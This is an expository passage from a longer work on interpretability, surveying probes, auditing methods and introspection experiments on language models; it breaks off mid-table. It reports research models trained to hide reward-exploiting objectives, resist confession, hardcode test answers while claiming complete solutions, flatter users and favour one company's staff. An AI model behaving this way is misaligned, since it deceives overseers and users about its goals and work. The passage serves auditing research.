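Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, focused almost entirely on a model's beliefs about its own sentience. With help from a research assistant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they wrote 51 base questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They asked each one about the model itself, about large language models in general and about humans. They also negated every version, which made 51 × 3 × 2 = 306 questions. They added about 60 questions on particular senses and about 80 on emotions.

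The extra versions serve as controls. A model that answers that humans are not conscious has probably not understood the question, and one that answers "yes" to both a question and its negation is not expressing a belief about either. Qwen3-32b, an openly available model, passed the first check, giving "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans, 0.08 for language models and 0.12 for itself.

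Kaiser and Enderby used truth classifiers, which are probes for whether the model believes the true answer is "yes", to test whether it believed its own denials. They trained these on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A classifier trained only on honest answers might just learn to predict what the model is about to say, so they added cases where they had told the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". They also added questions about whether the model knows how to make drugs or explosives, which models have reason to deny even though they probably do know.

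The most accurate of the three classifiers, a logistic regression, gave an average probability of 0.07 that the model took itself to be sentient. When the model was told always to answer "yes", it said that it was sentient, but this classifier's estimate stayed below 0.25, while the estimate of one of the others rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. The logistic regression also gave high probabilities on new questions where the model denied knowing about fraud or hacking, as it should if those denials were untruthful. The other two classifiers didn't flag those denials as untruthful.

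Kaiser and Enderby find no clear evidence that the models' denials are untruthful. They base this mainly on the logistic regression, because the other two classifiers gave more ambiguous results on the negated questions. They also point out that a truthful model can still lack accurate knowledge of itself.

Asking about three subjects also exposed a problem with the questions. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave an average probability of 0.56 to "you" having senses or sensory experiences other than sight, but only 0.04 to language models having them. The models' written reasoning indicated that they often took "you" to mean the user. Without the questions about language models in general, we might have concluded that GPT-OSS-20b believed it had senses such as smell.

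Asking many questions about one belief also makes it less likely that changes in a few answers will mislead researchers. When the researchers first prompted Qwen to attend to its own processing, its average probability of "Yes" rose from 0.05 to 0.31, largely because of a few questions, such as whether it can attend to its own mental states. Had they asked only that question, they could have reported that the prompt made the model believe it was sentient.

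### Generating questions from parts

Suppose a network has just read about several people, and we want to know which country it represents each of them as living in. With 50 possible people and 50 possible countries, there are 2,500 possible propositions, and a separate probe for each would be impractical. But 50 detectors for names and 50 for countries would cover them all, provided that we can also tell which name goes with which country.

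Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a system for Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2. It covers names, countries, occupations and foods. For each country i there is a direction uᵢ in activation space, and at each token the country probe computes

uᵢ · z

where z is the activation. It reports the country with the highest value, or no country if none exceeds a threshold. The other probes work in the same way.

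The probes for names and countries might find Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru in a text without showing who lives where. To connect them, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that the activations for a name and for its country each consist of two parts:

z(name) = f(name) + b(k)

z(country) = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the word's meaning, while b and c mark the pair k it belongs to. To locate these markers in the activations, the researchers removed the difference between the two pairs, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for changes to a name and a country that together restored the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the markers.

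The system then matches each country with the name whose marker fits it best. If the text places Greg in Italy and Laura in Peru, the output should include LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The system infers "lives in" simply because Italy is a country, since the experiment contained only one relation for each kind of thing. It might well make the same match if the text said that Greg had never been to Italy.

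Each test passage described two people with six propositions. Feng and colleagues scored each method by dividing the number of propositions in both its list and the correct list by the number in either, so both omissions and false entries lowered the score. On short stories, the probes scored 0.90 and direct questions to the model scored 0.98. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the stories, the direct questions fell to 0.48 but the probes stayed at 0.90. So the probes could recover what the model had taken from the text even when the model's answers no longer matched it.

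Still, the probes got the whole list right for only 55 per cent of the stories. In a text with three people, the markers for the second and third were hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues hoped that others would extend the approach to situations that change, but more recent evidence suggests this will be difficult. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B while it processed texts about boxes whose contents changed, and found no consistent record of the overall state in the activations at the last token. If a model works out what is in a box only when asked, there may be no complete list of propositions to read beforehand.

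The vocabulary is also fixed, so the system can produce new combinations but not new concepts. Chalmers suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, whose features don't have to be specified in advance, though he thinks much work remains. Some features might represent attitudes such as having a goal, and a similar method might bind these to propositions.

### Letting each answer choose the next question

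Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate propositions is relevant. We can find it by asking whether it is among the first 500, keeping the half that contains it, and repeating. With n yes-or-no answers, we can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Since 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, we need ten questions if every answer is correct.

A fixed list of ten questions would work equally well here. We could number the propositions from 0 to 999 in binary and ask, for each of the ten digits, whether the relevant proposition has a 1 there. But this fails when more than one proposition is relevant. If propositions 1 and 2, which end in 01 and 10, were both relevant, we would get a "yes" for each of the last two digits, the same answers we would get if only proposition 3, which ends in 11, were relevant.

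If five propositions are relevant, the number of possible sets is

C(1000, 5) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

and log₂ of this is about 42.9, so no method can guarantee finding all five in fewer than 43 questions. A simple adaptive method comes close. We ask "Is any of these active?" about half the candidates, continue with that half after a "yes" and with the other half after a "no", and find one proposition in at most ten questions. We then set it aside and start again, which takes at most 50 questions for all five. If we don't know how many there are, we must also ask before each round whether any of the rest is active. That adds five questions with the answer "yes" and a last one with the answer "no", for a total of 56. Asking about each proposition separately would take 1,000.

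Wrong answers raise the cost considerably. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time. The most information that one such answer can provide, in bits, is

1 − H(0.1), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.53, compared with 1 for a perfect answer. Finding one proposition among 1,000 takes 9.97 bits. Dividing by 0.53 gives about 19 questions on average, or more, to identify it almost certainly. Finding five would take at least 81. A cruder solution is to ask each of the original ten questions three times and go with the majority. This takes 30 questions and still finds the right proposition only 75 per cent of the time.

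These figures assume the errors are independent. A network that misinterprets a question may do so every time, and repeating the question then only makes a wrong answer look reliable. Rewording the question would be better, though the wording can also change the answer.

The method also assumes that the answerer can judge "Is any of these active?" for hundreds of propositions at once. A network under study might not be able to, and reading the list could activate some of the propositions. The grid provides natural groups that are easier to ask about. For example, we could start by asking whether the network had any goals concerning the user. But such groups rarely divide the possibilities evenly. If we expect a "yes" only one time in ten, even a perfectly reliable answer provides H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits on average, so we will need about twice as many questions as with even halves. A mistaken "no"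 about a large group also removes everything in it, so the answers to the broadest questions are most worth checking.

All this finds only propositions among the 1,000 candidates. A correct answer to an open question can name something that isn't among them. If it names one of the candidates, it can provide as much information as ten yes-or-no answers.

### How auditors have chosen their questions

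Researchers can compare ways of asking by testing them on models with planted secrets, because they know what there is to find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Such audits are hard to repeat because anyone who has learned the secret can't take part again, and later studies replaced the human teams with language models.

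In *AuditBench*, the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which chooses each new message based on the replies so far. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained away most of the models' confessions, so direct questions about secrets seldom worked. The investigator still succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its audits, and did well with behaviours such as flattery, which appeared in ordinary replies.

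Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator the results of a fixed set of 106 test scenarios from Petri, an automated auditing tool. The investigator's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent, and the behaviours it found changed. It found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Many of the scenarios give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, and they were not meant to cover every worrying behaviour. In audits where the investigator read the summaries of the results, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of these audits it used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. An auditor who uses both methods would therefore do better to explore freely before looking at the results of the fixed list.

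The success rate was highest, between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, when a second model wrote batches of 20 or 100 varied prompts, with an optional hint from the investigator. These prompts gave the model being audited the opening words of its reply, had it write the user's next message, or had it continue a piece of plain text. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, the rate stayed at about 35 per cent, partly because the investigator often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the audits where it could have had the model continue a text, it never did.

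The advantage also depended on how the models had learned their behaviours, and was largest for models trained on documents describing those behaviours. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The model that favours Anthropic researchers shows how varied prompts can help. The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism by choosing its own questions. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so nobody had to think of that category beforehand. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

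Evidence that points to the right subject isn't always enough to find a behaviour. One model hardcodes the expected answers to programming tests it can't pass, and presents the result as a complete solution. Its activations contained features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues consider it easy to check whether evidence supports a given hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

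Patterns across many answers can help with this. The auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* reads one answer to each question, each from a separate conversation, and is told that a model with a real hidden behaviour tends to name the same one repeatedly. If the same unusual aim appears in answers to questions about quite different things, the auditor has a hypothesis that none of the questions had to mention.

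## Asking the network itself

Once the questions are chosen, the obvious candidate to answer them is the network under study, since anyone who can use it can also question it. Suppose the loan network has refused an application, we ask whether the user's suggestion influenced the decision, and it answers "yes". For this to be a report rather than a guess, the suggestion must have influenced the decision. Information about that influence must also reach the computation that produces the answer, and the answer must depend on it, so that the network would have said "no" if the suggestion had made no difference.

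An answer can be true without depending on how the network made its decision. Language models are trained on plenty of text about chatbots that flatter their users, so the network might report being influenced every time anyone asks. Those reports would sometimes be correct, but we couldn't learn anything about this particular refusal from them.

The way a language model processes text also limits what it can report. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer uses what earlier layers computed. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a model questioned after a decision can still draw on the states behind it. But if the effect of the suggestion first appears in layer 50, earlier layers can use it only through text the model has already written. If the model puts its preferences into words in layer 40, it can't draw on that effect directly.

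### Privileged access

In her February 2026 post *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li defines introspection more strictly, as "privileged, causal self-consistency".

Self-consistency means that the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internal mechanisms. For example, if a medical model changes its diagnosis to agree with the user, it should say so. The match is causal if changing one side changes the other. Training the model to flatter less should then change its description of itself, and training it to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them more.

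A model M1 has privileged access to itself if it describes itself better than another model M2 can describe it, when M2 has the same training and computing resources and can see M1's inputs and outputs. If M1 doesn't outperform M2, it might just be good at guessing what models like it tend to do.

A self-report can be useful without privileged access. If M2 describes M1 as well as M1 does, M1's answers are no less accurate, though we could have asked M2 instead. Privileged access matters most when nobody can check the answer, because an outsider will usually guess the most plausible reason for M1's behavior, and the researcher particularly needs to know when the real reason was different.

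### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having models predict their own behavior. They asked a model, for instance, what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers checked the prediction by giving the model the prompt in a separate conversation.

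They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of this kind about its own behaviour. Then they trained a second model on the same facts about the first model and tested both on new sets of tasks.

| Behaviour to predict | Correct when the model predicts itself (per cent) | Correct when another model predicts it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short replies | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
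| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a follow-up question sways Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |

More data would probably not have closed the gap in the first row, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it was not simply repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

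The bottom row is more important for our purposes, and it shows no advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. GPT-4o predicted whether pressure from a user would sway Llama slightly better than Llama did, and this is the kind of influence a report should include. The models also failed to predict properties of their longer replies, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable.

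Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then report the property it was asked about. This would explain both the successes and the failures, because the method is feasible for a single word but not for a whole review. The model would have real privileged access, but only to what it would do. A loan network with this ability could report that it would refuse an applicant, but we could find that out by submitting the application, and the network might still be unable to explain why.

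Those models date from 2024, and results since then conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites Song and colleagues (2025), who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

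### Guessing from the input

Some experiments seem to show that models can read their own activations. In one by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 8B processed short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby you love her. The researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations. After being shown some examples with their group labels, the model labeled new descriptions much more accurately than chance.

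Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The classifier did at least as well as the model. In another version, they sorted the descriptions along a direction in activation space chosen to be unrelated to the meaning of the text. A model that could read its activations should still have managed this, but Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

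Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment about belief by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly each model still favoured Paris. The models then had to classify this strength into one of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. A classifier given only the embeddings of the two names in the statement, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier used something as simple as how common the names are, since models learn more about things that appear often in their training data.

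This shows that the models could have been guessing from the input, though it doesn't prove that they were. A test of self-report therefore needs a comparison with a guesser that sees only the input. Before concluding that the loan network knows its own reasons, we should give the same application to another model and ask it to guess those reasons. If its guesses are as accurate as the network's answers, the answers are no evidence that the network has access to its own reasons.

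### Reporting the weights behind a choice

One way to prevent such guessing is to give a model preferences that nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. Every item has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character picks whichever option has the higher score

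ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where each x is an attribute's value on a common scale and each ω is its weight. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without mentioning the weights. They used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. They asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work this out by looking back at their choices.

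The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Still, GPT-4o's reports accounted for only 29% of the variation in its weights (0.54 squared). The reports can suggest which attributes matter, but they are too inaccurate to rely on for any single attribute.

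Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. While learning to prefer low ceilings, a model may also have learned to report that Macbeth prefers them. Its report would then come from a stored fact about the preference rather than from the preference itself. An auditor might not mind as long as the reports are accurate, but if the model stores the preference and the fact separately, later training could change one without the other, making the report false without warning.

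### Noticing an injected concept

To test whether a report depends on a current state, a researcher can create the state and then ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, does this with a method called concept injection. He recorded a Claude model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words. The difference v is a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and meanwhile changed the activations h in one layer to

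h + α·v

where α sets the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used a suitable strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, although the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 per cent given that sample size. Injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no".

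A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it could have noticed that it was talking about bread and inferred the injection from that. Lindsey also wants to rule out the case where the pattern for "love" pushes the model to complete "I am thinking about" with "love". Answering whether there is anything unusual to report requires a further step, since a push toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

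To study intentions, he also inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, and the model then called the word an accident. But when he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. So it seems to judge whether it meant to say something partly by consulting its earlier activations. We would hope it does the same when we ask whether it had decided to refuse before reaching the end of the form. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter the activations can make the model claim an intention it never had.

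### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent responses, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7 per cent. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9 per cent of cases for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

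The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

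Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Two further experiments support this. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while its correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. An injection that continues during the response seems to gradually push the model towards the right word, much as it would when the model writes any other text.

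Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it mostly avoided this mistake, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials at one injection strength. At the better layers, "yes" answers were more common for the real question than for any of these controls, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the models have some ability to introspect.

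Singh and colleagues even doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original task, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and it chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. This suggests that the models respond to anything odd, not just injections. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple check for overly large activations would also detect injections, but that would not be self-knowledge.

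More recent work uses tighter controls. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has models report where in the text an intervention took place, which has a definite right answer, and scores only the first token of the reply. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares reports under real interventions with reports under sham interventions, reports under random changes that disturb the model equally, and the guesses of an observer who sees only the visible output.

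For questions about attitudes, a network's failure to identify content is a bigger problem than any doubt about whether it can detect that something is there. If it answered that some goal was active and then guessed which one, the report would include an invented reason. Detecting anomalies is also of little use for finding a network's ordinary aims. A goal that the loan network acquired in training is part of its normal state, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might inject a thought, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

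A model can also answer "no" even though its activations carry information about the injection. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied noticing anything, activations in the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this signal.

### Which states a model can put into words

These results don't establish which of its states a model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, address this using global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that most of what the brain does is automatic and only a small selection of information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts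 their posture without their noticing, but who can describe a plan to go shopping.

Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in Claude. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the tool measures the average causal effect of a pattern of activations on the model's eventual output over many different contexts. The average matters because a pattern that makes the model say "France" in just one context may be part of a fixed routine, while one that does so across many contexts represents something the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it ever says it.

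Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these patterns the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places it in a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it for several purposes, such as recalling the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities.

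If this is right, a network can leave something out of a self-report without being dishonest. The loan network could mark down a certain postcode through automatic processing that never enters the J-space, much as people maintain their posture. It would then sincerely deny using postcodes. The same goes for any aim that works as a fixed routine, however much it affects the output.

The lens could also help a researcher decide what to ask. If "postcode" is active in the J-space while the network makes its decision, the network at least has information it could report, and a denial deserves more suspicion. But the lens identifies only concepts, so finding "refusal" in the J-space wouldn't show whether the network expected a refusal, aimed at one or was trying to avoid one.

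### Training for self-report

Perez and Long's proposal to train models on checkable questions about themselves has since had some success. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models a second time, on correct reports of the weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

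They then asked the models about 100 new characters. The models had no special training on these characters and had to rely on the preferences they already had. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, so training on planted preferences also improved reports of the models' existing ones. But all of these preferences were between items with five listed attributes, and there is no evidence yet that the benefit extends to reports of goals or suspicions.

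In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues run interpretability experiments in which they intervene on a model's internals and record what happens, then train the model to describe the result in words. According to Li, the models explained their own computations better than other models could on three types of explanation, especially when there were few training examples. She expects this advantage to be common because a model already uses its own internal representations, whereas another model must first learn to interpret them.

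In OpenAI's work on confessions, from December 2025, a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cut corners. The method's weakness is that something has to judge the confession's honesty during training. An admission that the model skipped a test is fairly easy to recognise, but a statement about an aim that left no trace in the answer is much harder to judge. The method therefore shares the general problem of training only on questions that someone can grade.

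Training can also have the opposite effect, as with the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess.

### When training falsifies its own labels

Training a network to describe itself also changes the network. Suppose we find that the user's suggestion raises the loan network's probability of refusal by 0.20, and we train the network to report this figure. By the end of training, the real effect may have fallen to 0.05. The network's answer of 0.20 would then match the label but be false.

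Li suggests that researchers can deal with this by measuring everything again throughout training, by doing so occasionally, or by keeping the original labels and hoping that the network doesn't change much. Repeating the measurements is safest but takes a lot of work, because each label may require many interventions.

The labels can be slightly wrong from the beginning. Plunkett and colleagues deliberately trained their models to report the intended weights, even though the models had learned these only approximately. If the labels had been the actual weights, a model could have improved its reports by learning that its weights usually differ from the intended ones in the direction of common sense.

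Examples can also be too easy. Li points out that in "Paris is the capital of", anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" influence the next word more than "the". A model could learn to give this answer from what it learns about sentences, without learning anything about itself. The examples should include cases where the obvious answer is wrong, such as a loan that the network refused despite a high income and a clean record.

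Li sees a benefit in training a model so that its behaviour and its descriptions of itself match. A model that has to act in line with its own descriptions may come to rely on reasons that people can understand, which would make it more predictable. This is useful to a developer who is still building the model, but less so to an auditor who wants to know why the bank's current network has refused so many people, because the training may remove the habit the auditor is looking for.

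The auditor could train a copy of the network instead of the original. They would then have to check that the copy still makes the same decisions as the original, and that its reports fit measurements made after training better than they fit measurements made before. If the reports fit only the old measurements, the copy has probably memorised its labels. Binder and colleagues' test with altered behaviour follows the same logic.

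### How accurate reports can arise by themselves

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau reported that a model can learn to describe its preferences without any training on descriptions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 fictional characters, as in the earlier study, and measured both its choices and its reports during training. They trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

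| Stage of training | Correlation of the model's preferences with the intended ones | Correlation of its reports with its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000 the model already chose well, but its reports of its preferences were barely accurate. By step 3,000 its choices had improved a little and its reports had improved enormously. The reports of smaller models never became as accurate. Two of them, with 4 and 8 billion weights, chose about as well as the larger model, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their preferences. So a model's skill at a task doesn't show how well it can report on the task.

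Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the model stores its preferences. When they removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, the version from step 3,000 reacted five to six layers earlier than the one from step 1,000. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which normally fails to report its preferences accurately. This forced it to store the preferences early, and its reports became much more accurate. A preference probably has to be available before the model reaches the layers that put it into words.

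This led them to a test that doesn't involve reading the report. If a report depends on the preference it describes, the same parts of the network should be important for choosing and for reporting. They estimated each part's importance by attribution patching, which switches the adapter on gradually and calculates how much each of its parts contributes to the resulting change in the output. Doing this once for choices and once for reports gives two long lists of numbers, d and s, and the similarity between them is

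cos(d, s) = (d · s) / (|d| |s|)

This is 1 if both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

The test covered 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, which is too late for the reporting process to use.

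Attribution patching only approximates the effect of an intervention, so they also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

The test distinguishes between groups much better than between individual models. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate reporters and 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If the scores followed normal distributions, a cut-off at 0.28 would accept only about 2 per cent of the inaccurate reporters, but it would also reject about 41 per cent of the accurate ones. A high score is therefore good evidence for a report, but a low score is only weak evidence against it. Some of the accurate models with low scores may be giving correct answers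 that don't depend on the preferences they describe.

The conditions were also unusually convenient because the researchers had put each character's preferences into a separate adapter, so they knew which weights to examine. Ordinary training spreads a goal throughout a network's weights, and nobody has shown that the test works in that case. If it did, we could assess reports about states that we have no other way of checking.

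### When a self-report is worth using

How much an answer is worth depends on how often the network reports an influence that is there and how often it reports one that isn't. Suppose it admits to 20 per cent of the real influences of some kind and makes a false admission in 3 per cent of the other cases. These figures are similar to Opus 4.1's success rate and the upper limit on its false alarms, though nobody knows the rates for ordinary attitudes. If we thought beforehand that there was an even chance that the postcode had influenced a refusal, a "yes" raises the probability to

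(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.87

whereas a "no" lowers it only from 0.50 to about 0.45. A "yes" is also weak evidence when the influence is unlikely in the first place. If only one refusal in a hundred involves it, the same "yes" leaves the probability at about 6 per cent.

Self-reports are therefore most useful as hypotheses that the researcher can test by intervention. If the network's answer includes the time of the application as a factor in its decision, we can resubmit the same application at another time and see whether the decision changes.

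We can trust a network's self-reports more when it has accurately answered similar questions with known answers, an observer who sees only the input does clearly worse, and nothing in training has rewarded denial. But this accuracy doesn't extend far beyond the topics tested. A network that accurately reports its preferences between flats may still be wrong about why it refuses loans, so the test questions should come from the area being investigated. For the loan network, a tester could plant a few random preferences in a copy and check whether the copy reports them.

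A self-report is least useful for showing that something is absent. When the loan network's self-report is that postcodes don't affect its decisions, the auditor should still change the postcode on a few hundred applications and count how many decisions change.

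## Asking a second model that reads the activations

A network may be unable to put one of its states into words, or its training may have rewarded it for denying that state. In either case, a researcher can still record its activations and give them to a second model, called an activation reader, along with a question. For example, we could record the loan network's activations while it decides and ask the reader whether the user's suggestion affected the decision. But the reader is also a trained language model and can also guess, so how much we can trust its answers depends on how it was trained to answer.

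### How to put a question to activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a reader on examples with known answers. Each example has an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary message, such as a question about the colour of the sky. The model under study, Llama 3 8B, processes both, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15. OpenAI's o1-preview writes questions and answers about the instruction. One answer might be that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The reader, a copy of Llama 3 8B, receives the recorded activations in place of some tokens in its prompt, followed by the question, and training makes the right answer more probable.

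A reader that always received the activations for the instruction could simply recover the instruction's words, so in some examples Pan and colleagues supplied only the activations for the user's message. These still carry some trace of the instruction, because later tokens draw on earlier ones. The dataset had 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 were about goals, 3,359 about personas and the rest about information in the prompt.

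In one test, a hidden instruction told the model to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The user asked for a sentence containing "antidote", and the model wrote one about a codebreaker and encryption, which might equally suggest Alan Turing. The reader had only the activations for the user's request. Asked for the model's most famous discovery, it named information theory. Over many hidden instructions, the reader did 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, which could read both the request and the reply.

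Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to a much wider range of questions. To read three activations from layer 18, they would give the reader, which they call an Activation Oracle, a prompt like this one:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Did the user's suggestion influence the decision?

The first three question marks are placeholders. The oracle processes the prompt normally through its second layer, where it has an activation h at each placeholder. The researchers then add the recorded activation v after rescaling it:

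h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h. Since v/|v| has a length of 1, the added vector points in the direction of v but is always as long as h. If |h| is 10 and |v| is 200, the formula adds a vector of length 10. This lets the oracle handle activations from different layers without adjusting for their size, but it discards whatever information the length of v carried. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the activations grew far too large during training.

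They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | The LatentQA conversations | An answer such as "formal and professional" |
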